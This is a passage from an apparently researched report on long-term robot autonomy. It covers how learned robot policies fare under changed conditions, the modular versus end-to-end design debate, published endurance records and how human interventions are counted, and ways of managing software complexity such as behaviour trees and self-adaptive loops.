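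If this carries over to real robots, a slipped camera could do more harm than a change of season. But the camera tests pool many different changes of viewpoint, so they don't show how much a shift of a few millimetres would matter. Simulated lighting on a tabletop is also much milder than low winter sun on a wet road. The evidence on changes to the robot's body is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues describe one test as a change to the robot's "appearance or embodiment", but *LIBERO-Plus* defines it as a different starting pose for the same arm, and none of the tests included a worn joint.

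Scores under unchanged conditions were a poor guide to how well the models handled changes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on the standard tasks but averaged 73.9 per cent across the six changes other than wording. The best average across those changes was 85.3 per cent, from Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had the lowest standard score. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and Wang and colleagues have fully verified the test set-up for only three of them, including π0.5 but not Xiaomi's. Still, a buyer who chose a robot for a year's work by its standard score could easily choose the wrong one.

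### One network or separate parts?

Roboticists disagree about how much written code neural networks should replace. In May 2025, six of them formally debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at the ICRA robotics conference in Atlanta, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues later published the arguments in Science Robotics as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025). Part of the dispute is whether to train a single network end-to-end or keep separate parts with defined boundaries.

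Figure argues for a single learned system. Humanoid robots have traditionally had one controller for walking and another for handling objects, with written rules for switching between them. The robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. Figure calls these handoffs slow and brittle, and it has a point about the physics. Lifting a heavy pan changes the robot's balance, and a step forward changes what it can reach, so neither controller can work well without accounting for the other. The division also makes it difficult for a robot to use its legs and arms together, as it does when it closes a drawer with its hip.

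In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for keeping the modules separate for now, because engineers can test, repair or replace each one independently. He accepts that end-to-end models will eventually win, but robot data is still scarce. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of came to about one year. In the meantime, robots that combine learning with conventional engineering can do paid work and collect data as they go. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Figure develops end-to-end robots and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines use the mixed approach.

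The best direct comparison so far favours separate parts. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robot arms in which several existing networks estimate distances, identify objects and propose grasps, and a conventional planner works out the movements. If a drinks can blocks the crackers somebody has asked for, the planner adds a step to move the can. The system needed no robot training data, yet across the real and simulated tasks it had a higher average success rate and finished faster on average than a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. An outside team ran some of the trials on its own robot.

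TiPToP contains many neural networks, so this doesn't show that written code beats learning. Its distinguishing feature is that people can read what passes between its parts, such as a distance map or the goal "crackers on tray". This let Shen and colleagues trace most failures to unstable grasps. The system captures the scene once and plans everything before moving, so it doesn't detect when an object slips, whereas π0.5 takes in new images throughout the task. Shen and colleagues see combining their planner with learned policies like π0.5 as the way forward, which concedes much of the case for end-to-end control.

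The separate design also makes it easier to correct for a moved camera. TiPToP converts points in the camera image into positions in the room with a written formula that includes the camera's position on the arm. If the camera slips, a technician can measure its new position and update the formula, whereas an end-to-end policy may need new training. Until someone notices the slip, however, TiPToP would also reach for the wrong place.

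Splitting a system helps only with changes that one of the parts can handle. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model with one network that turns an instruction into simple steps and another that carries them out. Rewording the instruction is unlikely to do harm, because the first network translates it before the second moves the arm. A change of lighting lowered the model's success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but a change of camera view lowered it from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent, a worse result than that of any of the six models Wang and colleagues tested.

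Tracing a failure to one part is also harder than Goldberg's argument suggests. *NovaPlan* (2026), a robot system that plans with generated video, assigns each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot use. By this rule, tracking objects in three dimensions had the highest failure rate, 20.0 per cent, followed by estimating depth, at 12.9 per cent. These rates could help engineers decide what to repair first, though they come from only 30 trials. A different rule, such as one based on which later stage could have caught the mistake, might assign the failures differently. Engineers could not apply either rule to an end-to-end network, because it provides no intermediate results.

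Evidence from driving is less clear. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compared four end-to-end systems with four modular ones in a simulator. The modular systems scored better overall at junctions with traffic lights, but results varied greatly among systems of the same type, and earlier tests had found many faults in the modular systems as well. The choice between end-to-end and modular design apparently mattered less than how well each system was built.

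In practice the two designs overlap. Figure describes Helix 02 as a single neural system, but it trained System 0 separately, and the joint targets that System 0 receives are physical quantities that engineers can record and check. By 2025, Ambi's machines, which combine learned and conventional parts, had sorted over 100 million parcels in four years. They still dropped a parcel a few times an hour and needed a person to help, so they are a better example of commercial success than of long-term autonomy.

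Quartey tries to restore a readable boundary within the learned part. In one of the dissertation's systems, a network outputs a movement and a prediction of what the movement will achieve, for example that the robot will be holding the book. A planner can use these predictions to track the robot's progress and replan when something goes wrong. The predictions also come from a network, so they are subject to the same distribution shift as the movements.

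## How long do robots run today, and what stops them?

Indoor robots have worked for several weeks at a time with occasional repairs, and Mars rovers have worked for many years with a team on Earth planning their days. The humanoid robots that companies presented in 2026 have recorded runs of eight hours to nine days, but most of these records don't include how often a person had to help.

### Weeks in offices and laboratories

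The STRANDS robots operated for a total of 104 days over 43 separate runs in 2014 and 2015, in offices and a care facility in Vienna. In 2014 the team aimed for a run of 15 days and achieved seven. In 2015 it aimed for 30 and achieved 28, which Hawes and colleagues believed to be the longest continuous run by an indoor service robot that could do several kinds of task.

These figures understate how often bystanders helped. When the robot's bumper touched something, a safety circuit stopped it from driving, and it had to ask somebody nearby to push it clear. People did this 177 times, or nearly three times a day, during the two deployments of 2015, which lasted about 62 days in total. Under the project's rules, none of these pushes ended a run.

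The CoBots, four robots on wheels at Carnegie Mellon University, drove 1,006 kilometres between 2011 and 2014, escorting visitors and carrying objects on 12 floors of three buildings (Biswas and Veloso, 2016, *The 1,000-km Challenge*). They made 3,199 trips, which averaged 24 minutes and totalled 1,279.5 hours. The robots could not recharge themselves, so no trip could have lasted for days.

Nobody had to correct a CoBot's estimate of its own position on 94 per cent of the trips. The other 196 trips needed 222 corrections, or about one for every six hours of driving. Over 80 per cent of these came within the first half kilometre, largely because the operator had entered an inaccurate starting position. Biswas and Veloso were testing localisation, so they did not count other kinds of help. The CoBots had no arms, so they asked people for help with anything that needed hands, and emailed the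 researchers if nobody responded. One robot sent an email when it got stuck because somebody had blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes. The researchers then made the robots drive more slowly past the office there to reduce the noise.

Manuela Veloso, who led the project, said in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that the robots had operated "without a single incident". She meant that they had never run over a foot or hit a wall. That is a claim about safety, and the robots could still have needed hundreds of interventions.

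*Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots* (Shengye Wang, 2020) describes three deployments of TritonBot, a robot tour guide that greeted visitors to a building at the University of California San Diego, asked them trivia questions and led them to the laboratories. In February 2018, TritonBot and a second robot with the same software, BoxBot, worked for 109 hours over 18 days. In the summer of 2019, both robots stood still for about three months and only asked trivia questions. That autumn, TritonBot gave tours again, working for 195 hours over 44 days. The mean time between failures hardly changed over nearly two years of development, from 56 hours in the first deployment to 57 in the last, but the average repair time fell from 5.9 to 3.6 hours.

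*AutoInspect*, a more recent system for industrial inspection, ran on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot for 49 days at a robotics test facility in 2023 and for 35 days beside the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, in 2024. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) sorted interventions by severity, which makes their record easier to judge than most. At the test facility, 12 of the 25 interventions were minor, such as a change to the map. In nine, somebody had to correct the robot or restart part of its software, and in four they had to restart the whole software system or its computer. At the reactor, ten of the 16 interventions were minor. The longest stretches without a serious intervention were 14 and 15 days.

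### Years on Mars

Opportunity explored Mars from January 2004 until June 2018, when a dust storm cut off its solar power. Curiosity has been working there since August 2012. Perseverance landed in February 2021 and broke Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by its 2,006th Martian day, a distance that took Opportunity almost 15 years.

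Perseverance is faster largely because it does most of its own driving. collectSPACE reports that the rover has covered more than 90 per cent of its distance with AutoNav, its system for assessing the terrain and steering around hazards, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier version on Opportunity and Spirit. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives 6.2 per cent for Curiosity. These shares depend somewhat on which driving modes count as autonomous, but the difference between Perseverance and the older rovers is very large.

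However, the rover is on its own only while driving, and engineers at JPL plan each day's activities in detail, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* explains. The navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead and chooses a path around obstacles. Human planners normally set the waypoints, the intermediate points on the path. In a demonstration on 8 and 10 December 2025, AI models set them instead, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The team tested the commands on a detailed simulation of the rover before the two drives, which covered 456 metres, as *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* reports.

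The rovers therefore show that a robot can last for many years, but not that it can work alone for that long. They work unattended for hours or days, and then people on Earth review the results and send a new plan. The same people rescue the rover when something goes wrong, as they did during Spirit's memory fault. A hospital could hardly employ such a team for each of its delivery robots.

### Hours and days for humanoid robots

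According to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Interesting Engineering report, Figure's second-generation robots handled sheet metal at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. The number of cars is a weak measure of endurance because it depends on how many parts of each car the robots handled, how many robots shared the work and how often somebody had to step in. Figure announced in September 2026 that it was retiring these robots, and it had most of them melted down at a foundry in Finland.

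In May 2026 Figure streamed its third-generation robots sorting parcels. It had planned to broadcast for eight hours but continued for about 200, and the robots handled 249,560 parcels, or around 1,250 an hour. Each robot worked for three to four hours before another replaced it.

On 19 October, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days in a row, covering about 560 kilometres in 1.2 million steps. He described the test as a side project to run the robot until it broke and to find faults that short demonstrations miss. The robot was attached to a power cable, carried no load and met no obstacles. Figure did not say whether a single robot completed all nine days, or whether the test was paused for maintenance.

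Xiaomi's robots worked a shorter time at a more useful task. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) describes a video the company released on 3 November 2026, in which humanoid robots sort side covers for centre consoles during an eight-hour shift at its car factory. Xiaomi claims that the robots detected and corrected problems throughout the shift without human intervention. It did not disclose how many parts they sorted or how often they succeeded. According to a post on a Japanese blogging site, the robots stopped twice to charge, after about three and six hours.

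Maxam also reports that Xiaomi's success rate rose from 90.2 per cent in March to 98 per cent in July. Those rates come from earlier tests, and the March test was of a different job, fitting nuts for three hours. If the robots had sorted one cover a minute at 98 per cent success, they would have made about ten mistakes during the shift. That could be consistent with the company's claim only if the robots noticed and corrected every mistake.

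AGIBOT, another Chinese manufacturer, put six of its G2 robots to work in an open convenience store in Shanghai on 2 and 3 November. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours, including 147 coffees and 369 item deliveries. Another 683 tasks, nearly two fifths of the total, were greetings. Four of the six robots passed the assessment at the end. TechSpot's sources did not specify whether individual robots needed charging, maintenance or human help.

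The longest of these factory and shop records therefore covers days, and only because the robots replaced one another. Lou Lingtong, who manages a Chinese sewing-robot company, told Xinhua that humanoids are good at single steps but cannot yet manage a whole production process without human help (*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026).

### Time switched on and time at work

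BoxBot ran for 2,431 hours in the summer of 2019 without a failure, but it stood in a laboratory that few people could enter and interacted with people for only 3.67 hours, about 0.15 per cent of the time. TritonBot's mean time between failures was 952 hours when it was also standing still, and 57 hours in the autumn, when it was moving around and meeting the public. The autumn figure is a much better indication of what a working tour guide robot can do.

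Even the 57 hours are too favourable if read as working hours. The operator's autumn log records the same software fault 14 times in 195 working hours, so this fault alone stopped the robot about once every 14 hours. Wang's 57 hours presumably include time on the charger.

*AutoInspect* has the same problem. Staniaszek and colleagues report a mean time between interventions, excluding minor ones, of 78 hours at the test facility and 140 hours at the reactor. These averages count every hour of the day and night, though the robot normally went on two short missions a day. Its missions took only 13 hours of the 49 days at the test facility and 19.5 hours of the 35 days at the reactor. Measured by mission time, the robot needed a serious intervention about once an hour at the test facility and once every 3.25 hours at the reactor. This measure somewhat understates the robot's reliability, because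 its software kept running between missions and some of the faults developed then. But a customer who wanted inspections around the clock should not expect 140 hours between interventions.

The table shows why the records are hard to rank.

| Robot and setting | Duration | Work done | Human help | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS robot, office, 2015 | 28 days in one run | On tasks for 51% of permitted time (whole deployment) | No unrequested expert help; pushes by bystanders allowed | Hawes and colleagues |
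| Four CoBots, university buildings, 2011–2014 | 1,279.5 hours in 3,199 trips | 1,006 km | 222 position corrections; other help not counted | Biswas and Veloso |
| TritonBot, tours, 2019 | 195 hours over 44 days | 17.5 hours with visitors | 46 entries in operator's log | Wang |
| BoxBot, standing still, 2019 | 2,431 hours | 3.67 hours with visitors | No failures | Wang |
| Spot, test facility, 2023 | 49 days | 13 hours of missions | 13 interventions, plus 12 minor | Staniaszek and colleagues |
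| Spot, fusion reactor, 2024 | 35 days | 19.5 hours of missions | 6 interventions, plus 10 minor | Staniaszek and colleagues |
| Perseverance, Mars, to October 2026 | 2,006 Martian days | 45.22 km, plus scientific work | Daily plans from Earth | NASA, in collectSPACE |
| Figure 03, parcels, May 2026 | About 200 hours, robots taking turns | 249,560 parcels | Not reported | Figure, in Le Fil Robotique |
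| Figure 03, treadmill, October 2026 | 9 days | 1.2 million steps | Not disclosed | Figure, in Le Fil Robotique |
| Xiaomi humanoids, car factory, November 2026 | 8 hours | Not disclosed | None, according to Xiaomi | Xiaomi, in Maxam |
| Six AGIBOT G2s, shop, November 2026 | 24 hours | 1,730 tasks | Not disclosed | Press reports, in TechSpot |

Nobody independent of the developers counted the interventions in any of these cases, though the university teams at least published their definitions and failures. The companies' robots generally did far more per hour. Figure's robots handled more parcels in ten minutes than the STRANDS robot completed tasks in a day, but a STRANDS task, such as checking a fire door on the other side of a building, takes longer than turning over a parcel.

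The older records are also of little use for judging robots with learned policies, because the STRANDS robots, the CoBots, TritonBot and *AutoInspect* mostly planned their movements with maps and written code, even where neural networks handled some of the perception. Their developers could usually find the cause of a stop and correct it. A humanoid that sorts parcels with a trained network might be more capable but harder to keep running for a month, and the published figures are not enough to determine whether it is.

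### Hardware, software and people

Broken machinery caused few of the stops indoors. In 2014 the STRANDS team's own software caused most failures, because programs crashed or waited for each other forever. After the team improved it, outside hardware and software became the main problem. Of the seven runs in 2015, four ended because of faults in outside products, such as USB drivers, power cables and the network, two because of bugs in the team's software, and one because a decorator switched the robot off.

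Hardware and software faults are not always easy to tell apart. The 28-day run ended when the robot's motors stopped responding to commands, which an update to the motors' built-in software later fixed. TritonBot's laser scanner stopped sending data three times in the autumn of 2019, and each time it worked again after somebody switched the whole robot off and on. Neither case required a new part, but the 2018 deployment did have some real hardware failures, including BoxBot's worn-out batteries, a broken charging port and a loose wheel.

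One small defect can also account for a large share of the failures. The fault that stopped TritonBot 14 times was a broken connection between the program controlling its behaviour and a service that only kept records. It appeared after an update to a software library that was no longer maintained, and Wang left it unfixed to study repeated failures. At the fusion reactor, five of the six non-minor interventions happened because a program that managed the robot's other programs sometimes shut them all down when an operator reconnected. The core navigation software caused none of the interventions there.

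Another *AutoInspect* bug appeared only after accumulated heat had slowed the processor, and Staniaszek and colleagues think they might never have found it in a short test. *Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot that ran for 16 days without hardware errors. But its software twice failed to send the signal to return to the charger, and somebody had to step in before the battery ran out.

People often caused trouble for TritonBot. About ten of the 46 entries in the autumn log describe someone, usually a stranger, turning its head, pressing its emergency stop or muting its microphone. One muted microphone went unnoticed for a whole day. The robot was running normally by most technical measures, but it couldn't hear replies from the visitors it tried to talk to.

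Robots can also keep running while making poor decisions. Visitors sometimes left in the middle of a tour, and TritonBot kept describing the laboratories to an empty corridor. In the Shanghai shop, the cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin at night, left its route and ran outside. The shelf-stocking robot worked too slowly to keep the shelves full. TechSpot mentions no mechanical breakdown in either case. Both robots failed the assessment because of their behaviour, and operating time alone would not have shown a problem.

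These proportions will probably change as runs get longer. Robots don't wear much in a few weeks indoors, but the older Mars rovers had failing wheels and memory after several years. Humanoids have many joints that carry heavy loads, so they may wear out sooner than a wheeled robot in a corridor. Figure's treadmill test is a sensible way to find out, if the company publishes what broke and when.

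### What the missing counts leave open

Without a count of interventions, nobody can calculate how long a robot works between them. The Shanghai results would look the same whether people had helped the six robots twice or 200 times. A shop owner therefore couldn't use the results to decide how many staff to keep on the night shift, and that number largely determines whether the robots save money.

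Eight hours without an intervention, even if confirmed, would be weak evidence that Xiaomi's robots rarely need help. If they needed help every 2.7 hours on average, at random times, they would still complete about one eight-hour shift in 20 without it, since exp(−8 ÷ 2.7) is about 0.05. A company that filmed enough shifts could therefore publish one with no interventions. Even if it filmed only one shift and the robots needed no help, an average as low as 2.7 hours would still be just about plausible. By the same reasoning, a robot would have to run for three months without an intervention to show with 95 per cent confidence that it averages at least a month between them.

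Task counts have the same limit. Xinhua reports a company's claim that a G2 robot at an electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. This is much better evidence than a video without numbers, but a robot that averaged one error in every 760 tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run. At the same speed, that robot would make an error roughly every 2.7 hours, or about nine per day of continuous work.

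Fleet totals don't show how long a robot can run without help either. OTTO by Rockwell Automation's *10 million hours and counting* reports that the company's transport robots have driven for over ten million hours in factories around the world, which is good evidence that customers find them useful. But 1,000 robots driving 10,000 hours each would produce the same total as 10,000 robots driving 1,000 hours each, and the total would count all those hours however often the robots needed help.

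## Can complexity be removed or kept in separate parts?

The tour guide robot TritonBot repeatedly stopped because its connection to a service that only kept records broke. Its developer could have left out the record-keeping, or separated it so that its failure did not affect the tours. Removing parts reduces what engineers must understand and verify. Separating them leaves the total complexity about the same, but engineers can examine one part at a time, and a failure in one part need not stop the others.

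### Leaving things out

Most of the advice in NASA's 2009 study of flight software concerns incidental complexity, because better design decisions can remove it. The study recommends a written reason for every requirement. NASA's handbook already asked for this, but projects often left the reasons out, and some requirements were unnecessary or too strict. For example, if a hospital wanted its delivery robot to arrive within ten seconds of the scheduled time, the developers would need software to predict lift queues and corridor traffic. If a nurse explained that within five minutes was good enough, most of that software would be unnecessary.

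NASA also wants hardware engineers, programmers, testers and operators to compare design options together. A cheaper wheel sensor can look like a saving to the hardware team but cause months of work for the programmers. The study found that projects often skipped such comparisons or did them superficially. It calls good software architecture (how a program is divided into parts) the most important defence against incidental complexity, and recommends spending more of the budget on it early. Ready-made software needs similar scrutiny, because features the project doesn't need can interact with those it does and require more testing.

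The study acknowledges that some of this is common sense, and it explains quite convincingly why projects ignore it. Managers under pressure cut everything except coding, nobody checks whether teams follow the rules, and old software seems safe because it has already flown.

Leaving something out can also shift the work to someone else. Project teams often decide not to fix a defect because operators can work around it. NASA points out that this replaces a one-time cost with a continuing one, and that the risk of operator error grows as workarounds accumulate. If a fix would take a programmer 40 hours and the workaround takes ten minutes a day on each of 20 robots, the workaround will take as much time as the fix in 12 days, and about 6,000 hours over five years. A workaround that makes sense for a short demonstration can therefore be a poor choice for a robot meant to run for years.

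### SlothBot and robot ecology

SlothBot's design left out most of what a mobile robot normally has to do. The solar-powered robot, about 90 centimetres long, hung from a 30-metre cable in the Atlanta Botanical Garden and measured temperature, carbon dioxide and other conditions. Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist then at Georgia Tech, got the idea from watching sloths in Costa Rica. "SlothBot embraces slowness as a design principle," he said in Georgia Tech's *‘SlothBot in the Garden’ Demonstrates Hyper-Efficient Conservation Robot*.

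The SlothBot team considered alternatives to a cable for moving through a forest, according to ASME's *Georgia Tech's SlothBot is Engineered to be Slow*. Wheels get stuck in mud and branches, a climbing robot would be complicated and might fall, and drones use too much energy. A robot on a cable can only move forwards or backwards, so a single number describes its position and it hardly needs to plan a path. Moving slowly saves energy and does little harm to the task, because the weather in a garden does not change from one second to the next.

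Egerstedt calls the general approach robot ecology. Egerstedt, in *Robot Ecology*, proposes designing robots around the constraints of their habitat, as ecologists explain an animal's behaviour by the constraints of its environment. His doctoral student Notomista (2020), in *Long-Duration Robot Autonomy*, expressed this as a robot that does nothing unless it has to:

minimise ‖u‖²
subject to c_surv(x, u) ≥ 0 and c_task(x, u) ≥ 0

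Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and battery charge, and u is its control effort, such as the commands to its motors. The survival condition, c_surv, might require enough charge to last the night, and the task condition, c_task, might require a measurement at a certain place. As long as both hold, the best choice is u = 0, and the robot stays where it is. If shade reduces the charge too far, the robot makes the smallest effort that satisfies the survival condition, such as creeping towards a sunny spot. (The dissertation enforces such conditions with control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system within safe limits.)

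Engineers more often look for the control that performs a task best according to some model. Notomista argues that this approach is fragile over long periods, because the best control depends on precise assumptions that will probably stop being true. A robot that only has to stay within limits can tolerate more error in the model, though its limits could be wrong too.

SlothBot's makers installed it in May 2020, hoping it would last a few months, and it stayed up for 13 (Georgia Tech, 2021). It shut down once, in December 2020, and a doctoral student had to remove faulty capacitors and rebuild its circuits. Egerstedt said that it had lived "on its own" for more than a year, but students visited every week for about an hour to lower it from the cable and check its motors and batteries. They made more than 50 of these inspections, and nobody knows how long SlothBot would have run without them.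 This record does not support the claim in ASME's picture caption that SlothBot can monitor a forest "for years without human intervention".

The garden also made the robot's task easy. Notomista had designed a version with two linked bodies that could switch wires at a crossing, but the garden robot ran on a single cable and never had to switch.

RaccoonBot, a later robot from Egerstedt's group, replaces even more software with mechanics. *RaccoonBot* (Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt, 2025) explains that SlothBot relied only on the friction of its pulleys to stay on the wire. RaccoonBot has a worm gear, which lets the motor turn the wheels but stops the wheels from turning the motor. If the power fails, the robot stays in place without a program having to detect the failure and apply a brake. It also has a simple way to find sunlight. When the power from its solar panel falls more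 than 20 per cent below the best value so far, it moves along the wire in shrinking steps until it finds a better place. In tests, it climbed a 40-degree slope and stayed on a swinging rope. UCI's *Inspirations from Nature* (2025) reports that the robot now hangs near the entrance to a state park in California, but does not say how often it has needed help.

SlothBot is simple partly because people simplified its surroundings by putting up the wires it travels on. *Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring* (2025) compares robots for observing nature and notes that SlothBot needs this infrastructure. It gives SlothBot four points out of four for autonomy but only one for resilience, while four-legged robots get two for autonomy and three for resilience. These scores are rough judgements by researchers who favour four-legged robots, but they reflect a real trade-off.

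### The case for general-purpose robots

A hospital cannot run cables to every bed, and its doors, lifts and drawers are built for human bodies and would be expensive to rebuild for specialised machines. *Recompositional Robotics* (Swanbeck, Salfity et al., 2026) summarises the idea behind humanoid robots, which is that one sufficiently capable body with a sufficiently general policy could do a broad range of useful tasks. A hospital would then need only one set of spare parts, and a correction found on one robot would help all the others.

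Several simple robots can also fail more often in total than one complicated robot. Suppose a general-purpose robot has 50 essential parts, and five single-purpose robots that together do the same work have 20 each. If every part has a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours, the general-purpose robot fails every 200 hours on average. Each single-purpose robot fails only every 500 hours, but one of the five fails every 100 hours, so technicians have twice as many repairs to make. But each failure stops only one job instead of all five.

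In *Deployment Is Not Destiny* (2026), Swanbeck and colleagues argue against general-purpose robots, which they describe as often overbuilt for their tasks and still unable to adapt to needs that nobody anticipated. They are promoting their own alternative, robots with exchangeable parts, but their point about overbuilding is hard to dismiss where a task is as narrow as SlothBot's. Where people need many different things done in a building they will not alter, much of the complexity is essential, and the remaining option is to organise it well.

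### Modules, layers and containment

A module is a part that the rest of the system uses only through a fixed interface, an agreement about what the part needs and what it provides. A hospital robot's localisation module might need laser scans and provide a timestamped position in metres, with an error estimate, ten times a second. Engineers could replace the laser with cameras without changing the route planner, as long as the new module provided positions as agreed. The agreement has to cover more than the format, because correctly formatted positions that arrive half a second late may cause the planner to steer the robot into a door frame.

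Engineers also separate layers that run at different speeds, as in Figure's Helix 02. A fast motor controller cannot wait for a slower route planner, so it follows the latest path it has and stops the robot if that path is more than, say, two seconds old. If the planner froze, a robot moving at one metre a second would drive at most two metres on old information. The separation also lets engineers use slow, elaborate scheduling methods without delaying the corrections that keep the robot on its path.

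Fault containment means designing a system so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to others. NASA recommends it because it reduces the number of ways undiscovered defects can combine. Software with 100 defects, for example, has 9,900 ordered pairs of defects. If engineers could divide it into ten compartments with ten defects each, and no defect could affect another compartment, only 900 of those pairs could still combine. NASA calls this a protective measure because the software remains as complex as before.

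### A small behaviour tree

A robot also needs a way to decide which module does what, and when. Many developers use behaviour trees, which Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, describe as hierarchies of small, reusable nodes. The leaves are actions or conditions, and the nodes above them determine the order. A sequence runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback tries its branches in order until one succeeds. A tree for taking a blood sample through a door might look like this:

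```
Sequence: deliver the sample
├── Fallback: make sure the way is open
│   ├── Condition: the door is open
│   ├── Action: press the door button once, wait up to 20 seconds
│   └── Action: ask somebody nearby to open the door
└── Action: drive to the laboratory
```

The software runs through the tree from the top several times a second. If the door is shut, the condition fails and the robot presses the button. If the door opens, the fallback succeeds and the robot drives on. If the door hasn't opened after 20 seconds, the button action fails and the robot asks for help. All the recovery steps are in one branch, so a programmer could add another, such as trying a different door, without changing the rest of the tree.

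Because the software keeps checking the conditions, the robot also reacts if the door swings shut as it approaches. But if the door closes after the robot has gone through, the condition fails again, and the robot stops in the corridor to deal with a door it no longer needs. To prevent this, the programmer has to add another condition, "the robot is past the door", at the start of the fallback. A readable tree makes such an omission easier to find, but somebody still has to think of the missing condition.

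That is also the main limitation Rostamnia and colleagues found when they reviewed 31 studies and consulted researchers and practitioners. In an ordinary behaviour tree, developers have to write every recovery in advance. The tree cannot restructure itself, learn, or reason about uncertain information. Researchers have extended behaviour trees, for example by generating them from plain-language instructions or improving them through simulated evolution, but none of these methods met all the needs the review identified.

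### Separation in STRANDS and TritonBot

The STRANDS robots used several forms of containment. According to Hawes and colleagues, developers wrote each component to assume as little as possible about the others and to check that a service existed before using it. The system automatically restarted programs that crashed or began sending messages too slowly. Most subsystems ran only when a task needed them, which left fewer opportunities for errors. If a task failed or took too long, the scheduler stopped it and moved to the next.

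The navigation software had its own list of recoveries for each kind of failure. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the robot did not fail again within a minute or a metre. These are the results from the two deployments in 2015:

| Failure | What the robot did | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Asked somebody to push it clear | 177 | 148 | 54% |
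| No path found | Waited and retried, reversed along its own track, or asked for help | 707 | 993 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Drove its motors faster | 16 | 247 | 6% |

The robots recovered about 14 times a day, sometimes with help from bystanders. Individual attempts failed more often than they succeeded, but retrying made up for much of this. If each attempt had an independent 42 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 93 per cent of the time. On carpet, retrying was nearly useless, probably because the robot kept repeating the same action against the same obstacle.

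The average run grew from a little over a day in 2014 to about nine days in 2015. Hawes and colleagues credit these development methods with ending most crashes and deadlocks. The team also had another year to find bugs, so separating the parts cannot account for all of the improvement.

TritonBot's developer, Wang, put its programs in containers. A container packages a program with the software libraries it needs, so that updating a library for one program doesn't break another. A manager called Rorg started containers when the robot needed them and stopped them afterwards. In a one-hour test on the real robot, this reduced average processor use by 45.5 per cent and memory use by 16.5 per cent. Reducing the load can also help contain faults, because programs that never exchange messages can still affect each other by competing for the same processor. For example, if face recognition takes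 up most of the computing time, navigation may react too late.

TritonBot's programs also exchanged messages in a format that worked across versions. For example, if a new version of the speech program adds the visitor's language to its messages, an old program ignores the addition, and a new program that receives an old message uses a default language. An operator can therefore update one program at a time over a long deployment.

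Wang developed Rorg after TritonBot's first deployment, but the mean time between failures had hardly changed by the last deployment. The unfixed record-keeping fault lowered the later figure, so the comparison may understate the benefit of Rorg's containers. Even so, organising a robot's software well may not make it fail less often.

### Robots that rearrange themselves

A robot with separate parts could, in principle, also exchange or adjust them when its situation changes. The usual design for this is a four-step loop, which *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) calls the most widely adopted framework for self-adapting systems. The software monitors the robot and its surroundings, analyses any deviation from the expected state, plans a response and executes it. All four steps share a store of knowledge. If dirt covers part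 of a delivery robot's laser scanner, the monitoring step detects that distance readings are missing, the analysis step attributes this to the scanner rather than to an empty room, and the plan might be to drive more slowly and rely more on the cameras.

An adaptation can itself be dangerous, because nobody has tested the robot in its new state. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024, therefore adds a step called Legitimate between planning and execution. In *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, Larsen, Ali and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes apart old laptops and encounters a screw it cannot loosen. The software might plan to change the tool or apply more force, and the new step would simulate the plan to check that it is safe before the robot tries it.

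Every command from the loop to the robot also has to pass a separate checker, in case the simulation relied on false assumptions. In one of the project's cases, a ship may have to steer a zigzag course to collect data about how its behaviour has changed, which is safe only if nothing is close by. Larsen and colleagues put "guarantee" in quotation marks because wrong sensor data could mislead the whole system.

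RoboSAPIENS has produced more plans and simulations than results from working robots. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as in an early phase, with the loop still under construction. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) tested a mobile robot from PAL Robotics in simulation and said it was "planned to be equipped" with the loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) reported that the project had access to four real robots by May 2026, but it studied how to help engineers identify uncertainties rather than how well the loop works.

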